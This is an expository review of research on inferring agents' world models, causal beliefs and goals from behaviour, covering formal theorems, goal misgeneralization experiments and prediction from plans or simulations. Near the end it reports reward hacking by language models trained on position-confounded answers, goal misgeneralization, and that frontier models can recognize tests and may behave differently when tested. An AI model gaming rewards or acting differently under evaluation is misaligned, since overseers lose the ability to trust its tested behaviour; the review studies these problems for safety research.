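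*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided their failure rate is below ½. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives always succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't learn anything about the probabilities from a failure rate of ½. Below ½, the observer looks for the point at which the agent starts to favour the other action. The bound is weaker than for deterministic agents. With 50 runs, a probability of 0.5 and no failures, it is about 0.11 instead of 0.07.

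The result still holds if the agent can't see the state. A controller that gets no readings from its pump can run and repair it at random after the first action. Eventually it will have run a sound pump ten times, and each of those runs is as likely to wear the pump out as if the controller had been watching. Its best first action therefore still depends on the true probability, even though it will never find out whether it succeeded.

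As Cifuentes explains, this works only because the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent that always observed the same thing could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the dynamics. Goals about observations seem closer to how people judge real systems, so the extension covers fewer hidden-state agents than its title suggests.

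Cifuentes also makes the goals more realistic. The goal with ten runs, written out in full, lists all 1,024 possible sequences of results, and the goal with 50 runs lists about a million billion. Goals with only two alternatives, like the streaks in the experiment, are enough to recover the world model. With these goals, the error for an optimal deterministic agent falls in proportion to $(\log n)/n$.

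### Certifying one transition at a time

Real agents know some parts of their environment much better than others, and one poorly known part can invalidate a guarantee that covers every goal. Lu and colleagues therefore test each transition separately, using goals that require it to occur an exact number of times and whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. With $n$ runs, exactly $r$ wear-outs are likelier than exactly $r+1$ when the probability of a wear-out on each run is below $(r+1)/(n+1)$. So if a good agent with nine runs would rather bet on exactly three wear-outs than on exactly two or exactly four, it puts that probability between 0.3 and 0.4.

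If the agent sometimes fails, each choice rules out a smaller range of probabilities. The algorithm certifies a transition if none of the choices rules out its true probability. Using it therefore requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, for instance from a simulator, so the procedure can audit what an agent has learned but can't be used to learn about an unknown environment.

Lu and colleagues explain why the audit needs an outside reference. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, Lu and colleagues can construct a false world model in which the same policy does well. An observer who looked only at the policy and assumed the agent was competent could accept this model without noticing that it is false.

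For certified transitions, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p),$$

as long as the failure rate is below ½. In their experiment with $n=100$, this came to 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the bound of Richens and colleagues, which is loose for agents that rarely fail. They also tried a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops.

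### Causal models from known interventions

An agent can show its knowledge by coping with many changes to its environment, as well as by achieving many goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision after seeing some facts about the world. Someone intervenes on the world, for example by fixing the value of a variable, and tells the agent, which must then make a good decision without further training.

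A falling barometer and an approaching storm go together, but watching them doesn't by itself show which causes the other. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, an agent that knows that storms move barometers, and not the reverse, won't respond by taking its umbrella.

Interventions can reveal probabilities too. As before, suppose getting wet lowers the agent's utility by 10 and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 2, so the umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of a soaking is above 0.2. We tell the agent that, with probability $\lambda$, a sprinkler will come on and soak anyone without an umbrella, and we raise $\lambda$ until the agent takes its umbrella. If it does so at $\lambda = 0.1$, then $0.1 + 0.9p = 0.2$, and the agent's probability of rain, $p$, is about 0.11.

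Richens and Everitt prove that optimal decisions under all such mixtures of interventions determine the whole causal graph of the variables that influence utility, together with their probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the estimated probabilities grows in proportion to the loss, and weak causal links may go undetected.

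The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable, the observer must know the agent's utility function, and the agent's decision must not affect the variables, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of the payoff and not its average, an expected utility maximizer has no reason to react to it.

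Coping with new environments requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change in the same time step, one causing the other. An agent that knows how likely each pair of values is can achieve every goal in its usual environment. It needs to know which variable causes the other only when someone interferes with one of them.

### Memory when nobody announces the environment

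Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) note that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have extended the causal result to sequential decisions in which actions affect the environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, the paper by Yamin, Deka and colleagues, removes a different assumption, that the agent is told which environment it is in. The agent has to work this out from experience and remember it.

Suppose two environments require different actions at the same fork, and every good policy reaches the fork. A wrong choice there reduces the agent's return by 0.5, and its average return in each environment is at most 0.01 below that of an agent that knows which environment it is in. Ignoring discounting, the agent can then choose wrongly at most 2% of the time in either environment. If its memory were the same in both, it would choose the same way in both, so its memory must differ. Yamin and colleagues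 prove a general version of this result. Here it implies that the total variation distance between the two distributions of memory states is at least 0.96, where 1 means no overlap.

The test used a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork and the actions "up" and "down" are swapped in one of two environments. An agent without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because it often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. A simple classifier was then used to identify the environment from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, its accuracy was 48%, since nothing in the corridor shows which environment the agent is in. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, accuracy was at least 97% for the agents with memory and 50% for the agent without.

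A single bit for "swapped" is enough to separate two environments, so a memory that separates them need not contain a model of either. To recover the dynamics from memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume a set of extra goals that test one-step predictions and a memory that holds enough information to estimate how well each action serves those goals. In the grid world, they trained a decoder to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its memory and action. For the better of the two recurrent networks, the decoder was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. For the agent without memory, it did no better than guessing.

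### Causal beliefs from preferences

The causal results so far assume that the agent succeeds in the real world, so we can't use them to infer the causal beliefs of a badly mistaken agent. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) drop that assumption and prove a representation theorem in the tradition of Savage. Their agent ranks interventions, including simple ones such as "set the interest rate to 5%" and conditional ones such as "if unemployment is high, cut the rate, otherwise leave it alone".

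We can infer what an agent expects from its indifference between actions. Suppose a central bank is indifferent between raising the interest rate and raising it while also setting unemployment to 6%. Setting unemployment adds nothing for the bank, so we can say that it expects the higher rate to bring unemployment to 6% anyway.

Halpern and Piermont use five axioms. One is a consistency condition that makes the ranking behave like a sum over possible situations. The others require that the agent has no doubt about the causal equations, that every intervention has a definite result, that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, and that causation is never circular. A ranking satisfies all five exactly when it matches the ranking by expected utility in some causal model, given a probability for each setting of the outside factors and a utility for each complete outcome.

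Indifference can also mean that the bank doesn't care about unemployment, and then several causal models fit equally well. For the situations that the agent considers possible, the causal model is unique exactly when each variable has only one value that passes the indifference test after any given intervention.

Like Savage's theorem, this one needs a ranking of far more options than any policy reveals. It also still allows probabilities to be traded against utilities without changing the ranking, because the utility of an outcome may depend on the outside factors. We can therefore infer from a central bank's preferences what it thinks a higher rate would do to unemployment in a drought year and in a normal one, but not how likely it thinks a drought is.

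## Predicting the policy in situations it was not trained on

An observer who knows an agent's utility function, and knows that the agent correctly predicts what its actions do in the training environment, may still be unable to predict the agent's choices after the environment changes. This is because two sets of beliefs can agree about everything that happens in training but disagree about what would happen elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such an observer can predict.

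### A maximizer with an unknown causal model

Bellot and colleagues describe the agent's world model as a structural causal model. It has observed variables, such as a patient's treatment, blood pressure and recovery, and hidden variables that stand for everything else. Each observed variable is a fixed function of other observed variables and of hidden ones, and the hidden ones have a probability distribution. An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if a drug holds a patient's blood pressure at a set level, blood pressure no longer depends on fitness, but recovery still depends on blood pressure.

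The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its model. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and the observer can see it. As in any redescription, the model only has to account for the agent's behaviour, and need not be stored inside the agent.

An agent is grounded if, for every action, its model assigns the observed variables the same probabilities as the real training environment does. A grounded agent therefore has no distorted beliefs about the effects of actions in training. The observer also needs to know these probabilities, which requires data on every action, including those the agent has learned to avoid. A period of exploration could supply this data.

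After a change, the agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, because every model compatible with the training data ranks some other action above it. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all actions but one. With only two actions, weak and strong predictability are the same.

### Two models, two treatments

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients, A and B, to maximize the number who recover. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. In training, A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%, so the system prefers B.

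Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all high blood pressure. The table shows which treatments would cure each type of patient, according to two models the system might have.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Cured in training by | Cured on the second drug, Model 1 | Cured on the second drug, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | B | B | B |
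| 2 | Low | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Low | A | B | A |
| 4 | High | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | Low | Neither | B | A |
| Share cured by A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Share cured by B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the training data perfectly. They also agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was high anyway. But a system with Model 1 will choose B for patients on the second drug, and a system with Model 2 will choose A. More observation in the training environment wouldn't distinguish the models, because that environment never shows what happens to the other three types when their blood pressure is high.

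### When an observer can rule out an action

The training data still apply to the 40% of patients who would have had high blood pressure without the drug. B cures all of them and A cures half. The observer knows nothing about the other 60%. If B cures none of them and A cures all of them, B cures 40% of all patients and A cures 80%. B could therefore be worse than A by as much as 0.4, so the observer can't rule out A. In the opposite case, A is worse by 0.8, so the observer can't rule out B either.

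The general condition allows for a context $c$ that the agent sees before it acts, such as a symptom. Let $z$ be the value that the intervention sets. For each action $d$, let $k_d$ be the share of training cases that have both the context $c$ and the value $z$ when the agent takes $d$, and let $u_d$ be the average utility in those cases. Let $n_d$ be the share of cases without the value $z$, about which training gives no information. The observer can rule out action $d^*$ exactly when some other action $d$ satisfies

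$$\frac{k_d\,u_d}{k_d+n_d}\;>\;\frac{k_{d^*}\,u_{d^*}+n_{d^*}}{k_{d^*}+n_{d^*}}.$$

The left side is the lowest expected utility that $d$ could have after the intervention, which occurs when every unknown case shows the context $c$ and has a utility of 0. The right side is the highest expected utility that $d^*$ could have, which occurs when every unknown case shows $c$ and has a utility of 1. If there is no context, both denominators equal 1, which gives the calculation for the two treatments.

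A context makes prediction harder. Suppose that half the patients with high blood pressure have a headache, and that headaches do not affect recovery. If a patient on the second drug has a headache, B's lowest possible cure rate is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and A's highest is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. The gap between these two rates grows from 0.4 to about 0.63, because the drug might give headaches to everyone whose blood pressure it raises.

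The condition is very demanding even without a context. If the actions don't affect the variable that the intervention sets, it reduces to

$$P(z)>\frac{1}{1+a-b},$$

where $P(z)$ is how often $z$ occurs in training, and $a$ and $b$ are the average utilities of $d$ and $d^*$ in training cases with the value $z$. For the two treatments, $a=1$ and $b=\tfrac12$, so high blood pressure would have to occur in more than two thirds of the training patients. Since $a-b$ can't exceed 1, $z$ must occur in more than half of all training cases, however much better $d$ is. If a variable has ten equally common values, the observer can never rule out an action after an intervention on it. Behaviour in a single environment therefore gives guarantees only for interventions that impose what was already the usual situation.

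### Other changes and weaker assumptions

Experience in several environments can make an agent's choices easier to predict. Suppose an intervention sets both blood pressure and diet, and each already has the required value in 80% of training patients, independently of the other. Both have the required values in 64% of patients, just short of the two thirds needed to rule out treatment A. If the agent is also grounded in a trial where everyone followed the diet, only blood pressure still matters, so the share rises to 80%. The observer can then rule out treatment A if the cure rates are the same as before. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can combine environments in this way, using whichever gives the best bound for each action.

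If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule anything out, whatever the training data are. Information about the new population makes the agent somewhat predictable again. Suppose the agent moves to older patients, and both it and the observer know that 90% of them have high blood pressure. Among patients with high blood pressure, B could then be worse than A by at most 0.56, while A could still be worse than B by as much as 1. This bound isn't tight, so an agent may be predictable even when the bound doesn't show it.

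Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions about the agent. If the agent only approximately maximizes utility, the worst-case gap must exceed the smallest difference it reliably acts on. If its probabilities for the training environment may be slightly wrong, the bounds widen. For errors of up to 0.1 in total variation distance, they sampled random distributions and found that B could be worse than A by up to 0.55, and A worse than B by up to 0.88. The exact worst cases are 0.6 and 0.9.

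A system might also pursue its own notion of health instead of the doctors' measure. Suppose it counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the doctors' measure. B could then be worse than A by at most 0.64, and A worse than B by at most 0.82. These bounds are informative, but this assumption alone can never rule out an action, because the lower bound on an action's advantage is always negative: it is 0.9 times the share of patients who are healthy by the doctors' measure under that action, minus 1. To rule out an action, the observer would also have to know how often the system counts a patient as healthy when the doctors do not.

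Knowing the causal structure helps the observer more. If no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery, patients whose blood pressure the drug raises will recover as often as those who always had high blood pressure. B would then cure everyone and A would cure half, so the observer could predict that the agent would choose B. Models 1 and 2 both violate this assumption. Bellot and colleagues show that a milder assumption, that an observed variable accounts for the hidden influence, also tightens the bounds. Such assumptions need evidence from outside the training environment, such as observations of how the agent reacts to many different interventions.

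### Does the agent think its decisions are fair or harmful?

A causal model also implies what would have happened to a particular person in other circumstances. On one account of fairness, a decision is fair to a person if its result would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues define an agent's fairness gap as the utility it thinks members of one group would have had in the other, minus the utility it expects them to have in their own.

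An observer can't usefully bound this gap from behaviour. If a group's average utility is $m$, its average utility if its members were in the other group could be anything from 0 to 1, so the gap could be anything from $-m$ to $1-m$. Suppose blood pressure is the protected attribute, and B cures one in three patients with low blood pressure. Under Model 1, B would cure two in three of the same patients if their blood pressure were high, a gap of +⅓. Under Model 2, it would cure none of them, a gap of −⅓. The possible range always includes zero, so an observer can never show from behaviour alone that an agent considers its decision unfair. The observer also can't show that the agent considers the decision nearly fair.

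Perceived harm is easier to determine. A treatment harms a patient if they would have been better off with the default treatment. With A as the default, the expected harm from B is the share of patients whom A would cure and B would not. It can't exceed 40%, because A cures only 40% of patients. It is 20% in Models 1 and 2, where B harms type 3 patients, but B could harm nobody in another model with the same cure rates. If A cured 90% of patients and B only 60%, every grounded agent would have to believe that B harms at least 30%. So an observer can't determine exactly how much harm an agent believes it does, but can sometimes show that the agent knowingly does some.

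### Which distortions mislead, and when

Many of the redescriptions from earlier sections fit a policy only by giving it false beliefs or an odd utility, so grounding rules them out. They can still be useful for prediction, but each fails under particular changes. For the table, we assume that the system adapts to each change according to what it really does, and that the redescription keeps its distorted belief or utility.

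| Redescription | What the system really does | A change it forecasts correctly | A change it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit-weighted beliefs | Picks the whole policy with the best average score | The agent can bet on the coin at every awakening, and each bet pays separately | A predictor reads the agent's code and rewards it if it would pay when asked |
| Belief that the run may end | Discounts later rewards | Some rewards arrive later | The agent can buy a shield against the run ending |
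| Pessimistic tilt: the coin's losing side has probability 0.73 | Has true beliefs and a curved utility function | The sure alternative to the coin rises from 2 to 6 | The agent may choose which side of the coin wins |
| Optimistic tilt: the gamble is certain to win | Imitates its own runs that returned 10 | The sure alternative to the gamble rises from 5 to 8 | A second gamble has better odds |
| Shaped reward: −9 for going left, 10 for acting in room L | Gets a reward only for acting in room R | Going right incurs a penalty of 1 | Someone swaps the two rooms |
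| Probability traded against utility: rain at 0.6, with a smaller cost of getting wet | Puts rain at 0.3, with a larger cost of getting wet | New evidence about the weather arrives | A sprinkler soaks one passer-by in four, and the agent knows this |

The shaped reward misleads in the same way as the others, though it involves no false belief. In each case, the original choices depended only on a combination of two quantities, such as impatience and the risk of termination.

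Engineers can also use the last column to design tests. If they don't know whether a system is impatient or expects its runs to end, they can offer it a shield in a simulation before it has to make a similar choice in the real world. Thinking of the right test is the hard part, because engineers who have considered only one of these descriptions have no reason to offer the shield.

### Agents that learned a different goal

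Bellot and colleagues mostly assume that the observer knows the agent's utility. For a trained system, several utilities, including the designers' reward, often fit the training behaviour equally well. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue some other goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations. They trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. In every training level, the same behaviour was optimal under a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. In another experiment, agents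 learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time.

An agent may persist in a learned behaviour even when its observations show that it is doing badly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, although its observations included them. The effect doesn't require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown numbers, in which it had to ask for the unknowns before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked for the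 value of 6.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measures how much training data it takes to exclude a rival goal. If scores lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the rival goal scores badly in a share $\alpha$ of training levels, an agent that always pursues it has an average score at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score can therefore produce such an agent whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$.

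In their experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. It kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% when the cheese usually lay on a dish. Together with the 2% for the coin, these results suggest that no single percentage is enough for every environment.

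Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory, an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on any mixture of the available levels. In practice, this training worked in the corner maze when only 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. But the adversary has to estimate the best possible score, and in the game with keys and chests its estimates were so poor that one of the adversarial methods did worse than ordinary training.

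Some agents have consistent preferences even between objects they never had to choose between in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, and retrained most of them to find a different one. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. For each agent, they gave every object a score, a kind of utility, based on the results from three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

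A utility function fits these agents well in new situations, but the last training reward alone doesn't determine it. After retraining on a second goal, the agents still valued features of the first. Shape usually mattered more to them than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents had preferred the object with the right colour.

Brown and Young could nevertheless forecast the preferences from the training history. Their model represents an agent by ten numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change them. It used the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents and predicted their preferences much better than chance. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. This is good evidence that training history can help choose between utilities that fit current behaviour equally well, although all the agents had the same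 architecture and acted in simple mazes.

Language models show similar effects. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always A. The models learned to choose answers by position.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues deliberately built a more extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They taught a small model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", about equally often. Alice answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", and Bob does the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to A questions, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to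 zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

The reward did not favor refusing B questions. Training only selected between two policies the model already had, and the one that scored well happened to refuse B questions. Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like this, but their experiment shows that a model can lose a skill in one setting because training improved the same skill in another. A redescription based on the training reward would not predict that loss.

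### Reading plans and running simulations

People with access to a system can sometimes predict its actions without attributing any utility to it. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared two ways to do this in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One is to read the agent's internal computations, and the other is to run the agent in a learned simulation of the game and see what it does. They trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

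Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a model of the game. The network predicted MuZero's next five actions 40% of the time when given only the current position and action, and 87% of the time when also given MuZero's plan. The other two agents, DRC and IMPALA, don't plan explicitly, and using the activity of their artificial neurons improved predictions only moderately. That activity didn't help predict whether they would step on a marked square. The square had no effect on the reward, so the agents may not have represented it.

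Simulation predicted DRC and IMPALA very well, even better than plans predicted the other two agents. But the simulation had to be accurate. Chung and colleagues made accurate simulation harder by shrinking the simulator's network, making the game randomly ignore some moves, or showing the player's character slightly out of place. Action predictions then generally got worse by more when they were based on simulations than when they were based on plans. An agent can make a usable plan without predicting every detail, whereas a poor simulation may put it in situations it has never seen. The results for the marked square were mixed. Since Chung and colleagues used plans for one pair of agents and simulations for the other, some of the difference may come from the agents themselves.

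If a good simulation of the new situation exists, running the policy in it is usually better than reasoning about beliefs and utilities. For the patients on the second drug, doctors could enter some cases and see which treatment the system recommends. A redescription is useful when nobody can simulate the new situation in enough detail, when there are too many situations to try, or when the system may behave differently because it recognizes a test. Barzdukas and colleagues note that frontier language models can often recognize tests.

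### Beliefs as useful fictions or real states

Bellot and colleagues take their approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that some systems are easiest to predict if we treat them as having beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance. Their example is a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description can help us predict what bears will do as the climate changes. But if the bear responds only to temperature, we will wrongly predict from the description that it stays awake through a cold winter with plenty of food.

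Philosophers disagree about what such a description implies when it works. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal is similar, since it requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the realist view that if describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, that is good evidence that it is one.

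Under the definition in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the better we can predict a system by treating it as an agent with a certain belief, the more it counts as having that belief. The paper adds that this approach is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes the models' beliefs and because the models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

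Representationalists set a stricter standard for belief, requiring an internal state with the right content and the right effects on behaviour (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025). The paper argues that agents built on language models can meet this standard because English serves as their language of thought. Some functionalists would disagree, since they define a belief by its role in human psychology, and these agents work very differently inside.

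The medical example is a problem for anyone who infers a system's real beliefs from successful predictions of its behaviour. Models 1 and 2 predict the system's behaviour in training equally well, but they contradict each other about patients on the second drug, so the system can't really believe both. Successful prediction might still show that the system is an agent of some kind, but it doesn't show which beliefs the agent has.

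A redescription can predict behaviour without matching the internal mechanism in situations where all compatible redescriptions make the same prediction. If the system's behaviour fits some grounded maximizer and the inequality for ruling out an action holds, the action is ruled out whether the system contains a causal model, a table of cases or something nobody has thought of. When the predictions differ, the observer needs either observations of new behaviour or evidence about the mechanism. If engineers could find out how the medical system computes the effect of blood pressure on recovery, they might be able to tell Model 1 from Model 2 before any patient took the second drug.

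A quantity inside a system that looks like a utility may not predict what the system will do in new situations. Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agents had two parts, an "actor" that chose the actions and a "critic" that estimated future reward to guide training. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Someone who took these values as the agent's utility would have concluded that its goal was to be at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

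The critic helped train the actor but played no part in choosing actions after training. To predict behaviour from an internal state, engineers therefore have to check that the state influences the agent's actions, for instance by altering it and seeing whether the actions change.
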